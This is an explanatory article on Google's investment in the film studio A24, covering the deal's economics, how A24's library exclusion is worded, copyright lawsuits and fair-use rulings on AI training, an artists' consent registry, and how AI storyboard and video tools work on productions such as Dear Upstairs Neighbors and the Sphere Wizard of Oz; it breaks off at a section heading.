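Selling video generation to film studios would not bring in much money by Google's standards. Google Cloud priced Gemini Omni Flash at $0.10 per second of video, and Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced a 30% reduction for version 1.2. If the reduction applies to that price, a second now costs about 7 cents. Suppose that someone generated an entire two-hour film and made 100 attempts for every second they kept:

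7,200 seconds × 100 attempts × $0.07 = $50,400

Google would need almost 1,500 such films to bring in $75 million, before the cost of the computers used to generate them. Cinema-quality footage would probably cost more, but most filmmakers will want to generate only part of a film. On this estimate, A24's own use of Google's video models could never justify the investment.

The larger customers are probably advertisers, software companies and people who make online video. Oberoi reports that Google promotes Omni 1.2 partly for producing versions of the same video for different audiences, which is more useful for an advertising campaign than for an A24 drama. An advertising agency might trust a tool more if a respected director had used it, and features that keep a character consistent in a film would also help in a commercial. Neither company has described this as a purpose of the deal.

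Cloud computing could bring Google more revenue. Cabili reports that Google's much larger investment in Anthropic already includes a cloud computing arrangement. A24 reportedly gets access to DeepMind's infrastructure, but no report says it must buy cloud services from Google. If A24 came to depend on those services, it could keep paying for them after the research ends.

### The value of the shares

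Google's shares in A24 could become more valuable, especially if *Elden Ring* and other expensive projects do well. If Google bought in at A24's 2024 valuation of $3.5 billion and the studio later reached $7 billion, the stake would be worth about $150 million. The $75 million gain would be roughly what Alphabet planned to spend on capital projects every four hours in 2026. Google could collect it only by selling the shares, and A24 is not publicly traded.

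Profit on the shares is unlikely to be Google's main motive, but owning them may make the research cheaper. Google could not recover a $75 million consulting fee, but it may eventually be able to sell the shares for as much as it paid or more. Even if the stake lost a third of its value, the partnership would have cost Google $25 million, plus its researchers' time and computing. That is a plausible reason to invest, though neither company has said why they chose shares over a fee.

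### Could Google have hired filmmakers instead?

A sceptic can point out that filmmakers' opinions usually cost much less than $75 million. *Hybrid Cinematography* (2026) paid seven people with four to fifteen years of production experience, each for a session of 45 to 60 minutes. *Map2Video* (2025) had twelve filmmakers try two ways of directing an AI video model, and kept the underlying models the same to isolate the effect of the interface. At a hypothetical rate of $1,000 a day, $75 million would buy 75,000 days of a filmmaker's time, or 375 people for 200 days each.

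ByteDance's record strengthens this objection. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes asking people to pick the best and worst videos for a given quality, then training three reward models on basic accuracy, motion and visual appeal. ByteDance repeated the process over several rounds. The method did not require a stake in a film studio. The resulting model topped two public rankings, ahead of Google's Veo 3. Its lead implied that people would prefer its clips to Veo's about 59% of the time when generated from text and about 67% when generated from an image.

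For *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance brought in experts from advertising and game production to judge storytelling and visual quality. Google also did well without a major studio. In 2026, the first version of Gemini Omni Flash, which predates the A24 deal, reached first place for video generation on another public ranking.

Public rankings measure which short clip people prefer, not whether a director can get the same kitchen twelve times or change one line of a scene without disturbing the rest. An hour-long paid session captures first impressions but misses the frustrations of the sixth week of production. DeepMind needs longer projects to learn about those, and A24 can provide them. But so could a partner like Primordial Soup, whose announced deal with Google did not include an investment. Feedback alone does not explain why Google bought shares in A24. The purchase makes more sense if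 Google also wanted the studio's reputation and relationships with directors, or if A24 asked for an investment in return for its time.

A24 is also a narrow sample of the film industry. Its directors are known for unusual taste, and those who volunteer to test AI tools will probably be the most enthusiastic among them. This matters less for feedback about errors than for feedback about taste. A continuity error, such as a window on the wrong wall, is a mistake in any film or commercial, so fixing it helps everyone. A preference for long silences or ugly lighting may suit one director and annoy the next. DeepMind can safely use A24's complaints about continuity to improve a general product, but it should let each director set their own stylistic preferences.

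The non-exclusive terms also limit Google's advantage. A24 can tell Runway or Adobe what is wrong with their tools, and those companies can find directors of their own, as Black Forest Labs did with Scorsese. Competitors can copy a useful feature once Google releases it, so the most Google can expect from A24 is a head start. But Google would have little use for a tool that only A24 could buy, and if it wants to sell to the whole industry, it has to accept that the industry can work with its rivals too.

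## Whether keeping A24's library out of the deal protects artists' work

A24 has reportedly kept its library away from Google, which addresses the fear that DeepMind would train a model on *Moonlight* or *Uncut Gems* and let anyone imitate them. Critics also worry that Google will learn from what directors do while they test its tools, and that its models had already learned from other people's films and videos before the deal.

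### Three kinds of material

Press reports word the exclusion differently, although most seem to paraphrase the same Wall Street Journal article. According to *Indie Companies*, an article on the critic Emanuel Levy's website, Google gets no access to "A24's content library or its data". Salon's wording is "A24's data or content library". *Google invests in A24 to build AI movie tools* (Weatherbed, 2026) refers to "film and television library data", and The Next Web refers to A24's existing library and its content data.

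In a contract, these could be four different promises. Under Salon's wording, Google cannot touch anything A24 holds, including scripts for unmade films. Under Weatherbed's, Google cannot touch data from the films and series in the library, but those scripts are not covered. "Its data" could mean either, depending on whether "its" refers to the studio or the library.

| Material | Examples | Does the exclusion cover it? |
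|---|---|---|
| Finished films and series | *Moonlight*, *Uncut Gems* | Yes, in every version, though less clearly for films A24 releases later |
| What a production generates | Scripts, storyboards, rejected takes, edits | Only if "data" means all of A24's data |
| What people do inside a tool | Prompts, corrections, ratings | Probably not, or not all of it |

Production files can reveal more than the film does. A scene might use one take, while the files also hold the thirty that the director rejected, perhaps with notes on why. A company training a model to judge performances would find all thirty-one more useful than the one in the film. *A24 hands Google DeepMind a seat*, The Executive Brief's summary of an IndieWire article, similarly describes A24's workflow as a more important asset than its films.

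The exclusion is hardest to apply to what people do inside a tool, because Google has announced that DeepMind will receive artists' feedback. So either feedback, such as corrections and ratings, doesn't count as "data", or the exclusion has an exception that nobody has reported. The unnamed source who told Rooprai and Chmielewski that this was not a data-training deal may only have meant that A24 is not selling a dataset. That could be true even if DeepMind trains on what directors type and draw. No Film School raises the concern that filmmakers who use the tools will be training Google's AI for free.

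The three kinds of material also mix in practice. If a director uploads twelve pages of script so a tool can draw a scene, then corrects one frame, DeepMind may have both the script and the correction.

Even the broadest version of the exclusion is a promise to A24, and A24's artists are not parties to it. American studios usually own the copyright in films they commission, so A24 could probably relax the terms later without asking the directors, unless a director's contract prevented it.

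### What Google's models learned from before the deal

No agreement with A24 can change what Google has already used for training. Weatherbed notes that Google's models learned from publicly available internet data. Anyone can see such material, but its owner may not have agreed to let Google copy it.

YouTube is the best-documented source. Google confirmed in June 2025 that it trains AI models on YouTube videos, according to CNBC's *Creators say they didn't know Google uses YouTube to train AI* (2025). A person not authorised to speak publicly told CNBC that the models included Gemini and the video model Veo 3. Google said it used only a subset of the videos and honoured "specific agreements with creators and media companies".

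YouTube had mentioned the practice in a blog post the previous September, but few people noticed. TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'* points out that the post promised several times to use videos "responsibly" without explaining in much detail what that meant. Google has not disclosed the size of the subset, but even 1% of YouTube's roughly 20 billion videos would be 200 million.

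Creators can stop companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia from training on their YouTube videos, but not Google, according to PetaPixel's *YouTubers Surprised That Google Uses Their Videos to Train AI Models* (2025). Uploading a video also gives YouTube a broad licence to it. Google restricts competitors' use of these videos. In 2024 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Bloomberg that if OpenAI had trained Sora on YouTube videos, it would be a "clear violation" of the site's terms.

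Google can justify its use of YouTubers' videos more easily than most AI companies can justify their copying, because YouTubers grant it a licence when they upload. The licence is a poor justification for using film studios' work, because a fan who uploads a scene from an A24 film cannot license A24's rights in it. Nobody outside Google knows how many such clips were in the videos it used.

Google may have trained on Kane Parsons's original YouTube series under the upload licence, and keeping A24's library out of the deal would probably not help him. A large media company might have negotiated one of Google's specific agreements, but Parsons was 16 when he posted the first episode. Weatherbed adds that, according to the Journal, Google and A24 hope to involve the studio's existing artists in their research, and names Parsons among them.

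### Studios' claims against AI companies

In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Warner Bros. followed in September, and the court has combined the two cases. The studios claim that Midjourney copied their films and characters to train its models, and that it gives users unlicensed pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek. Midjourney's main defence is that training is fair use, an exception to copyright.

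Midjourney also argues that the studios cannot benefit from AI tools while suing over how developers train them. In June 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some data on their own use of AI but refused Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reported that the company was still pressing for more data in July. A24 could face the same argument if it relied on DeepMind's models and later sued another developer over training, though no court has yet accepted the argument in the Midjourney case.

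In the latest significant order, on 29 September, the magistrate judge approved an agreement that helps the studios find out what Midjourney copied. Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the images and videos it used to train its video model and five versions of its image model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that a named person at Midjourney must also swear that nothing is missing.

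Midjourney has asked the court to dismiss one claim in the case, that it is responsible for infringement by its users. It relies on a March Supreme Court ruling that limited the liability of internet providers. The studios replied in August that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-October.

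Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. also sued MiniMax, a Chinese company, in September 2025. They accuse it of copying their films to train its video generator, Hailuo, which it had advertised as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", and of generating clips of their characters. If MiniMax trained its models in China, it could argue, as Midjourney cannot, that American copyright law does not apply to that copying, though the clips it delivers to American users raise a separate question. There is no sign yet of a ruling on fair use in the case.

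Disney has made a similar accusation against Google. In December 2025, the day before it announced its licensing deal with OpenAI, Disney sent Google a letter demanding that it stop infringing Disney's copyrights "on a massive scale". The letter accused Google of training its models on Disney's films without permission and compared its AI services to a vending machine for Disney's characters. Google replied that it uses "public data from the open web" and gives copyright owners ways to control their content. Variety soon reported that Google had removed AI-generated videos of Disney characters from YouTube, but the removals did not address Disney's complaint about training. Disney does not appear to have sued Google since sending the letter.

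Writers and illustrators are also suing Google jointly in California over the training of its language and image models. In *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), Cleary Gottlieb expected motions that could decide the case this year, but no fair use ruling has emerged. In a case closer to film, the YouTube creator David Millette sued Google over the use of YouTube videos for training. He dropped the case voluntarily, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025), so it did not settle whether Google may train on those videos.

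### What American courts have decided about training

American law lets people copy protected work without permission when the use is fair. Judges weigh four factors:

1. the purpose of the use, including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work
2. the nature of the work, since creative works get more protection than factual ones
3. how much of it the user copied
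4. the effect on the market for the work

The main AI rulings have depended mostly on the first and fourth fair use factors, according to an Ohio State University Libraries guide to the cases.

The only appeals court ruling so far went against the AI developer. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the start-up Ross Intelligence for copying Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law) to train a search engine. Ross said the training was fair use. A federal judge disagreed in 2025, and an appeals court in Philadelphia upheld that decision on 29 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

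Lawyers disagree about how much the Ross ruling will affect generative AI. Before the decision, Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) pointed out that Ross's system did not generate anything, that headnotes are not very creative and that Ross competed directly with Westlaw. The judges called it an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*), which suggests that they did not mean to settle the whole argument about AI. But Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) argues that the reasoning threatens generative AI companies too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court was wrong to treat the headnotes as copyrightable and that the ruling damages fair use.

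*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) interprets the ruling most broadly, as denying fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. If other courts agree, Lionsgate's deal with Runway will help every studio, because it shows that AI companies make deals for access to film libraries. A24's deal would add nothing to that evidence, since A24 reportedly licensed no data. However, Mills's interpretation goes much further than the phrase "ordinary copyright case" suggests.

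Two rulings on language models came from federal judges in California in June 2025:

- Authors sued Anthropic for training its models on their books. The judge accepted Anthropic's fair use defence for the training itself, but not for the permanent library of pirated books that the company had built. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and Mills reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026.
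- Other authors sued Meta over similar training and lost. Yet the judge thought that such training would usually be unlawful, and that these authors had failed to present the evidence they needed. Contreras (2026), a law professor, attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering" on the other side.

In February 2026, Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) described judges as moving towards agreement that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but sharply divided on other points. The next major decision will probably come from New York, where authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, which also claim fair use. At the end of October, the judge had not yet ruled on whether he could decide the fair use question without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told him that a transformative purpose would not be enough to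 make training fair use, and that knowingly using pirated copies should count heavily against a developer.

According to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026), Midjourney and Runway filed briefs supporting OpenAI, while some law professors and AI start-ups supported the authors and publishers. Lionsgate is in an awkward position because it owns thousands of films and part of a company that is defending OpenAI's right to train without permission.

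None of these rulings concerns video. Studios may have a stronger case than Thomson Reuters on the second factor, because a feature film is far more creative than a headnote. They may also do better than the authors who sued Meta if they can show that generated clips are taking viewers or licensing income from films. Google could reply that most people use its video models for advertisements and social media posts that no studio would have made. Even if the studios win, A24's directors could be disappointed, because copyright protects particular films and characters but not a style. Someone who uses AI to imitate a director's lighting and pacing without copying a particular scene may not infringe copyright.

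### The Human Consent Registry

Some artists are trying to make their wishes about AI readable by machines while the courts decide. The actor Cate Blanchett co-founded RSL Media, a nonprofit that launched for this purpose in May 2026 and is now called the Human Consent Foundation. It opened its Human Consent Registry at the European Parliament in June, the same week Google announced its A24 investment. Steven Soderbergh, who used AI-generated video in his John Lennon documentary, attended the launch, according to The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026). His support fits the registry's purpose of letting people permit AI as well as refuse it.

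The registry works in four steps, which Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* calls register, declare, encode and verify:

1. A person creates an account and verifies their identity.
2. They mark a use as allowed, allowed with terms or prohibited. Terms can include payment or credit.
3. The registry turns those choices into signals that software can read.
4. AI companies check the registry before using the material.

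Individuals can register for free, and agents and guilds can act for the people they represent. At launch, the service was open to people in the United States and the European Union, according to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches Human Consent Registry to Help Protect Your Likeness*. It covered only identity, such as a person's name, face, voice and movement, so a director could not use it at first to keep AI away from a film. Creative works were to follow, according to the launch announcement posted by the Nelson Meers Foundation, and the foundation's website now mentions permissions for them too.

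The fourth step depends entirely on the AI companies. The law firm Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) says that the standard is voluntary, has no legal force and gives nobody a new right to sue. A registered refusal could still be useful evidence in a case brought under existing law. Creative Artists Agency, one of Hollywood's largest talent agencies, has praised the standard for giving artists "clear, enforceable control", but that control, while clear, is not yet enforceable. A proposed federal law on digital copies of people's voices and faces could make refusals harder to ignore, but Congress had not passed it when Venable wrote in June.

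The registry would be least useful in disputes between A24 and its own directors. Venable notes that the standard does not specify what happens to works made for hire, whose copyright belongs to the employer or commissioning company. Many studio films fall into this category, so A24's permission might override a director's refusal. Venable also warns that powerful companies could make broad AI permissions a condition of employment. Marking his YouTube series "prohibited" would not cancel the licence Parsons gave YouTube when he uploaded it.

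The registry also has competitors, as several groups are developing their own signals for refusing AI training. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news media, says there is still no formal industry standard. An AI company might have to check several systems to respect artists' wishes, and could use the confusion as an excuse not to. Google does not appear to have committed to checking Blanchett's registry.

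### Contract wording that would settle the doubt

A24 and Google could remove most of the uncertainty about new work with a clause such as this:

> Google will not use Project Material to train, fine-tune or test any model, except a model used only for the production that supplied the material. "Project Material" means finished works, scripts, storyboards, footage, sound and edits; anything a user types, uploads, corrects or rates; anything the tool generates in response; and any captions, metadata or embeddings derived from these. Google may keep written fault reports that contain no Project Material. A24 may allow other uses only with the signed consent of the artists concerned, and may not make that consent a condition of employment.

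The definition is long so that it covers all three kinds of material. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a picture or a piece of text inside an AI system. They belong in the clause because Google could delete a storyboard but keep its embedding, which may preserve much of the drawing's content. The order in the Midjourney case similarly lists captions, metadata and embeddings because the studios wanted everything Midjourney had kept.

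The exception for fault reports would let the research continue. Engineers could still note a recurring mistake and test for it on invented scenes. DeepMind would lose access to the director's own drawings and choices, which are more informative, unless the director agreed to share them. That would be a real loss for Google, so A24 might have to accept less money or slower progress in return.

Two further terms would make the promise easier to enforce. Google should delete the model reserved for each production when the work ends, or give it to the production, because it is very hard to remove one film's influence from a model that has also learned from many others. A named Google employee should swear each year that the company has kept to the clause, as someone at Midjourney must now do about its training data. The clause should also remain in force after the partnership ends or A24 is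 sold.

Google could address the critics' objection to its earlier training only with a separate promise that the models behind the tools were trained solely on material whose owners had agreed. It is unlikely to promise that while it defends lawsuits over that training. A24 could instead use models from Adobe or Moonvalley, since its deal with Google is reportedly non-exclusive. Both companies say they train their own video models on licensed material.

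## What AI tools do on a film, from storyboard to final image

Scott Belsky of A24 Labs says the studio's tools will look nothing like prompted generation, in which a user types a request and gets back finished footage. *Modern Chisels, Longevity Conundrums, & Experience vs. Efficiency* (2026), an essay he published six weeks before the Google announcement, divides people who make things into content creators, who will give up control to work faster, and artists, who won't. For artists, Belsky favours what he calls Precision Generative Workflows. These combine ordinary production software, such as Blender and Premiere Pro, with small AI models, each trained on one subject, such as an imaginary animal or a place.

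Belsky was already making this argument as an executive at Adobe, where he told a company conference that a "Controls Era" would follow the "Prompts Era", according to RedShark News' *Prompts are so last month; Welcome to the Controls Era*. His claim needs checking against what the tools do, since he had products to promote at Adobe and now has a studio's reputation to protect. His essay contains two good tests: artists should be able to undo any edit, and changing one thing should leave everything else alone. If a director asks for a different coat and the lamp behind the actor moves, the tool has failed the second test.

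### From script to storyboard

To make an ordinary storyboard, a director and an artist divide each scene into shots and draw at least one frame for each, often with arrows for movement and notes on the camera. Directors use the drawings mainly to communicate with other people, and *CineVision* (Wei, Wu et al., 2025) describes storyboards as a link between the director and the camera, design, sound, costume and acting departments. Drawing every frame by hand is slow, and the result depends on the artist's skill.

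An AI-assisted version could work like this. Suppose a director is planning a scene in which two sisters share a small hotel room.

1. The director uploads two pages of script, photographs of the room and drawings of the costumes.
2. The software divides the scene into shots and fills in an entry for each. In one recent research system, *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State* (2026), an entry includes the visual content, voiceover, duration, depth of field, shot size, camera angle and camera movement. The director corrects these entries before the tool draws anything.
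3. The tool draws a frame for each shot.
4. The director moves one sister closer to the window, asks for the lamp to be off and rejects two frames completely.
5. The director shows the frames to the cinematographer and the production designer, who look for trouble.

In this example, they find some. The widest shot takes in three metres of wall, and the director wants a 35-millimetre lens. On a camera with a sensor 25 millimetres wide, which is a common size for cinema, the camera must stand this far back:

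3 metres × 35 ÷ 25 = 4.2 metres

The room is only 3.5 metres deep, so the crew will need a wider lens, a set with a removable wall or a different shot. Finding this out in a meeting is much cheaper than finding it out on the day of filming.

An image model could have drawn that shot without revealing the problem, because it can produce a view from outside the wall as easily as any other. The frame might even look more convincing than a pencil sketch. Storyboards like those A24 Labs is working on are meant partly to find logistical problems, according to TechRepublic. A tool can find such problems on its own only if it has the measurements of the room and the details of the lens. Otherwise people have to find them, as they do with pencil drawings.

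A24 Labs was building A24's storyboard application in June, but little else about it is public. Press reports do not name the model that draws the frames or any film that has used the application. They also do not describe what the director puts in or whether the output is still pictures or rough moving ones.

Belsky's claim depends partly on what a director gives the application. If the director enters pages of script and gets pictures back, the script is working as a long prompt. The application could still differ from prompted generation if the director can then correct the camera angle or move a character without describing the whole frame again.

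Wei and colleagues built a system like this based on interviews with a director and a cinematographer, each with more than ten years' experience. Both said that written descriptions of shots lead to misunderstandings, so the system asks for information in layers, starting with basics such as the time of day and the direction of the light, then details such as clothing. In a laboratory study with 24 people, participants worked faster with it than with two other methods. It can also redraw a scene in the style of Ridley Scott, which shows how easily a planning tool can offer a director another filmmaker's style.

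### Scorsese's storyboards

Martin Scorsese's work with Black Forest Labs is the best-known example of a major director using AI for storyboards. Blistein's *Absolute Cinema?* cites a New York Times report that Scorsese became a partner and adviser to the company in 2025, some time before this became public. The film he planned with its FLUX model stars Leonardo DiCaprio and Jennifer Lawrence.

In a statement on Black Forest Labs' *Visual intelligence for cinema* page, Scorsese says he has made his own storyboards for 70 years and has always found it hard to show other people what is in his head. He tested FLUX on a scene and found it "creatively freeing" to share the frames immediately with his production designer, art designer and cinematographer. The page is promotional and Scorsese advises the company, so his praise isn't independent evidence that the tool is good. His statement is better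 evidence that he wanted the tool to help him explain a shot to the people who would film it.

SiliconANGLE compared A24's plans with Scorsese's storyboards. In both cases the generated pictures can stay behind the scenes, while actors and a crew make the images audiences see. But Scorsese started using FLUX after decades of planning shots by hand, so he could probably tell at once when a frame was wrong. A first-time director might accept an attractive frame without having decided what the scene needed.

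Attractive AI storyboard frames can also cause trouble for the crew. In ScreenHub's *A24 and Google have partnered to develop AI filmmaking tools*, the game developer and artist Lucy Mutimer says that colleagues' "scrappy sketches" show her what they are thinking and often give her new ideas. She argues that going straight to a polished picture deprives the art team of time to develop its own ideas. Mutimer is talking about video games, but the same could happen on a film. If a storyboard shows amber light coming from the left, the cinematographer can't tell whether the director chose it or the software added it.

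The two experts Wei and colleagues interviewed wanted the opposite, a more exact picture that would prevent misunderstandings. A tool could serve both needs by drawing the parts of a frame that are already decided in detail and leaving the rest rough. That would be a small feature, and its designers would have to accept that some frames would look less finished than they could.

### How a video model makes a shot

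Most recent text-to-video models use a method called diffusion, according to *CamPilot* (2026). During training, the developers take a video clip and mix it with random noise, like the static on an old television:

noisy clip = √*a* × original clip + √(1 − *a*) × noise

The clip is untouched when *a* is 1 and pure noise when *a* is 0. The model takes the noisy clip and a written description as input and estimates the noise. With training on enough clips, it becomes good at distinguishing the noise from the picture.

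To make a new shot, the software starts with pure noise and the user's description. At each step, the model estimates the noise and the software removes a little of it, until a clip appears. The model typically works on many frames together, which helps an object keep its shape as it moves. At every step, the description pushes the result towards the kinds of clip that had similar descriptions in training.

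This process requires no camera, room or actor. The model can learn a good deal about how rooms look when a camera moves through them, but a basic text-to-video system has no floor plan for the director to check.

Text gives weak control mainly because many different clips fit the same sentence. The sentence "a tired woman types at a kitchen table at night" does not specify the camera height, where the table is, the rhythm of her typing or when she looks up. If a sentence leaves ten such choices open and each has four reasonable answers, more than a million different shots match it (4¹⁰). The software starts from random noise, so each attempt can produce a different one.

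*ShotVerse* (2026) reports that detailed descriptions alone do not give precise control of the camera, and that a model also needs geometric guidance, such as the path the camera should follow. Words like "slowly" and "to the left" leave room for interpretation, which a human camera operator can resolve by asking the director.

Filmmakers report the same difficulty. *Map2Video* surveyed 34 people who use AI to make films. Half of them mentioned problems with visual or spatial consistency, 12 had trouble getting a model to follow the prompt, and 11 struggled to place characters where they wanted them. They were recruited from online AI filmmaking communities, so these complaints come from people who wanted to use the technology. But the study first appeared in 2025, and the video models released since then are better at consistency.

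### Four ways to give a model more than words

Developers have several remedies, and a production can combine them:

- **Reference images.** The filmmaker supplies a picture of a character, costume or place, and the model uses it throughout the process along with the text. This fixes how something looks much better than how it moves.
- **Rough animation or a camera path.** The filmmaker makes a crude version of the shot, with simple figures moving at the right time and speed, and the model turns it into a finished-looking one.
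- **Fine-tuning on an artist's work.** A few pictures can teach an existing model their style or a character's design. A common method, called LoRA, leaves the original model alone and trains a small add-on. Belsky names it as one of his preferred techniques.
- **Editing part of a frame.** The filmmaker marks a region with a mask, and the model generates new material only inside it.

The noise formula helps explain how rough animation gives filmmakers control. In one common version of the technique, the software adds some noise to the rough animation instead of starting with noise alone. The more noise it adds, the further the finished shot can depart from the animator's version. The filmmaker can choose the amount, which gives much more direct control than changing the wording of a prompt.

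Camera paths can work in a similar way. *Auteur* (2026) describes passing a camera's movements directly to a video model that accepts them. If a model doesn't accept them, the researchers render simple figures from the camera's viewpoint and give the model the result as a guide.

*Map2Video* combines a path with a mask. The user chooses a street photograph, marks where a character should appear and draws the character's route on a map. The model then fills in only the marked area, so it can't accidentally change the rest of the street.

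These methods meet Belsky's two tests to different degrees. Masks are designed to contain an edit, whereas fine-tuning a model can affect every shot that uses it. A production can still keep the earlier version of the model and return to it.

### *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*

Google DeepMind used most of these methods on *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, an animated short about Ada, a woman whose noisy neighbours keep her awake until she begins to hallucinate. San Francisco SIGGRAPH, the local branch of a computer graphics organisation, says the crew had 45 artists and researchers. Connie He, who used to work at Pixar, directed the film and drew its storyboards. The production designer, Yingzong Xin, designed Ada and painted the settings, using cool colours for Ada's bedroom and rough neon brushwork for the hallucinations.

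The team expected AI to help because styles like these are extremely hard to animate by traditional means. According to Google, existing models could not follow such specific designs. So the researchers built tools that let the artists fine-tune Veo, a video model, and Imagen, an image model, on a few examples of their own artwork.

The models learned more than colour and texture from the paintings. Ada's hair, for instance, has a poof and a messy bun that must always show in her outline and never cover her face. A solid object could not look that way from every angle. After fine-tuning, Veo adjusted the shape of the hair as Ada turned her head, as a skilled animator would by hand.

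The team then tried directing the fine-tuned Veo with text. The results looked like Ada, but Google describes their movement as "random, uncontrolled, and often bizarre". This is strong evidence that prompts have limits, especially since Google sells a video model that people direct with prompts. Veo had already learned the character and the style, but text could not convey the timing of a facial expression or how Ada's sleepy fingers should move on a keyboard.

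So the animators went back to their usual programs and made rough versions of the shots, some in 3D and some in 2D, which the models turned into the painted style. The artists could adjust how closely a model followed the original movement. For one shot of a howling dog, they started with a painting and had Veo animate it. The first version looked too much like a photograph, so they switched to the fine-tuned model and kept revising.

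Every final shot took more than one attempt. The crew reviewed the work together every day, as on other films, and corrected parts of shots without regenerating whole shots. In one shot, Ada's hair needed a better outline, so a researcher marked the place with a rough mask and Veo added a tuft that matched the rest of the picture. At the end, the team used Veo to raise the resolution to 4K, a feature Google has since offered to other users.

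The film previewed at Sundance in January 2026 and later screened at Tribeca. No Film School's *Exploring the Hybrid AI and Animation Workflow Behind This Standout Short* covered it there as an example of combining AI with traditional methods.

The process came close to what Belsky describes. It began with drawings, kept the animators' timing and allowed local corrections. But it used versions of Veo, the same model that turns typed requests into video for anyone with an account. Belsky's distinction is therefore between ways of directing a model, not between kinds of AI, and it does not address objections to how Google trained Veo.

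According to Google, DeepMind researchers themselves converted the rough animation for several of the film's shots. Most productions don't have that kind of help, though *Ancestra* also did.

### *The Wizard of Oz* at Sphere

Google used closely related technology on *The Wizard of Oz* for a very different purpose. The 1939 film has an almost square picture, only a third wider than it is high. Sphere's wraparound screen in Las Vegas covers 160,000 square feet. Google Cloud's *Google and Sphere Announce Technology Partnership* (2025) lists three techniques for filling it:

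- **Super resolution** adds fine detail so that the old picture stays sharp at 16,000 by 16,000 pixels.
- **Outpainting** extends the scenery and the characters beyond the edges of the original frame.
- **Performance generation** uses Veo to create new movement for characters in the enlarged scenes.

If the original picture filled half the width of a flat, square screen, it would cover about 19% of the area, and new material would have to fill the other 81%. This is a rough estimate, since Sphere's screen is curved and the proportions vary from shot to shot. Close-ups are a particular problem. According to Android Authority, the team had to "zoom out" from the many shots of faces so that the character sat in the middle with more of the scene around them. The article calls this "completely re-making" the film.

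The researchers fine-tuned their models on individual characters, down to the Tin Man's lurching walk and Dorothy's freckles, according to BigDATAwire (2025). The same basic method taught Veo to draw Ada's hair. For the Oz characters, though, nobody could ask the original director or cast whether the result was right.

Some of the new material alters how the film tells its story. Engadget's *Google used AI to 'reconceptualize' The Wizard of Oz* gives the example of a scene in Kansas with Dorothy, Auntie Em and Miss Gulch. Uncle Henry is in the room but out of frame in some of the original shots. The wider screen shows him, so he has to do something while the others talk. Charley Grapewin, who played him, died in 1956, so someone else has to decide whether he looks worried or amused, and that choice affects the scene.

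Google's *The AI magic behind Sphere’s upcoming 'The Wizard of Oz' experience* describes a scene in which the original film's camera moves between the Scarecrow and the Tin Man, with cuts to Dorothy hiding behind a tree. The Sphere version aimed to keep all three in view together. Filmmakers use cuts to direct where the audience looks and when. Without them, viewers can look wherever they like, which may be more immersive but is not how the 1939 filmmakers told the story.

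The strongest reason for calling the Sphere version an alteration of a finished film is that outpainting and performance generation add images and acting that were never in the original, whereas restoring a scratched print tries to recover what was there. Sphere puts "create" in quotation marks when it describes making new performances. The producers also cut the film from 102 minutes to about 75, a major change that did not need AI.

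BroBible's *First Images From 'Wizard Of Oz' At Sphere In Las Vegas* was less careful in its criticism. It called the project a disappointing failure on the basis of early pictures, which are a poor guide to how a moving image looks on a screen of that size. Defenders can also point out that the original film is still easy to watch and that theatre companies constantly rework old plays. That would be a reasonable defence of a new show based on the film, but it is weaker here because the advertising uses the original title and the original actors' faces.

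### Savings in time and money

Productions have published few measurements of what these tools save. The clearest figure for finished footage is still Netflix's for *The American Experiment*.

| Project | Reported saving | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| *The American Experiment* | Half the usual time and cost for 17 minutes of footage | Netflix |
| *Critterz*, an animated feature | Nine-month schedule instead of years | The Next Web names nobody |
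| Scorsese's storyboard test | "Faster", with no figure | Scorsese, an adviser to the toolmaker |
| *Map2Video* | 1.2 times faster at recreating a given scene | The researchers who built it |
| Wei and colleagues' storyboard system | Shorter task times in a laboratory | The researchers who built it |

All of these measurements come from people with an interest in the result. The *Map2Video* figure has the clearest basis, because the same filmmakers tried both tools, but it is modest. At that speed, ten days of work would take a little over eight. The filmmakers were also copying a scene that somebody else had designed, whereas much of a director's time goes into deciding what the scene should be.

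The Next Web compares *Critterz* with the years that traditional animation typically takes. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from other things that make a film quick to produce, such as a simple design or a small cast of characters. A better test would give similar shots to two teams, one with AI tools and one without, and count every hour, including failed attempts and any researchers' time. *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* would have been a good candidate for this test, but Google's account of the film gives no figures for time or cost.

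A24's approach could succeed without large savings. Belsky wants artists to try more ideas before they commit to one, and a director who uses the time saved to test six versions of a scene may not finish any sooner. The benefit would be a better scene, which a company could claim more easily than savings because it is harder to measure.

### Which decisions stay with the director

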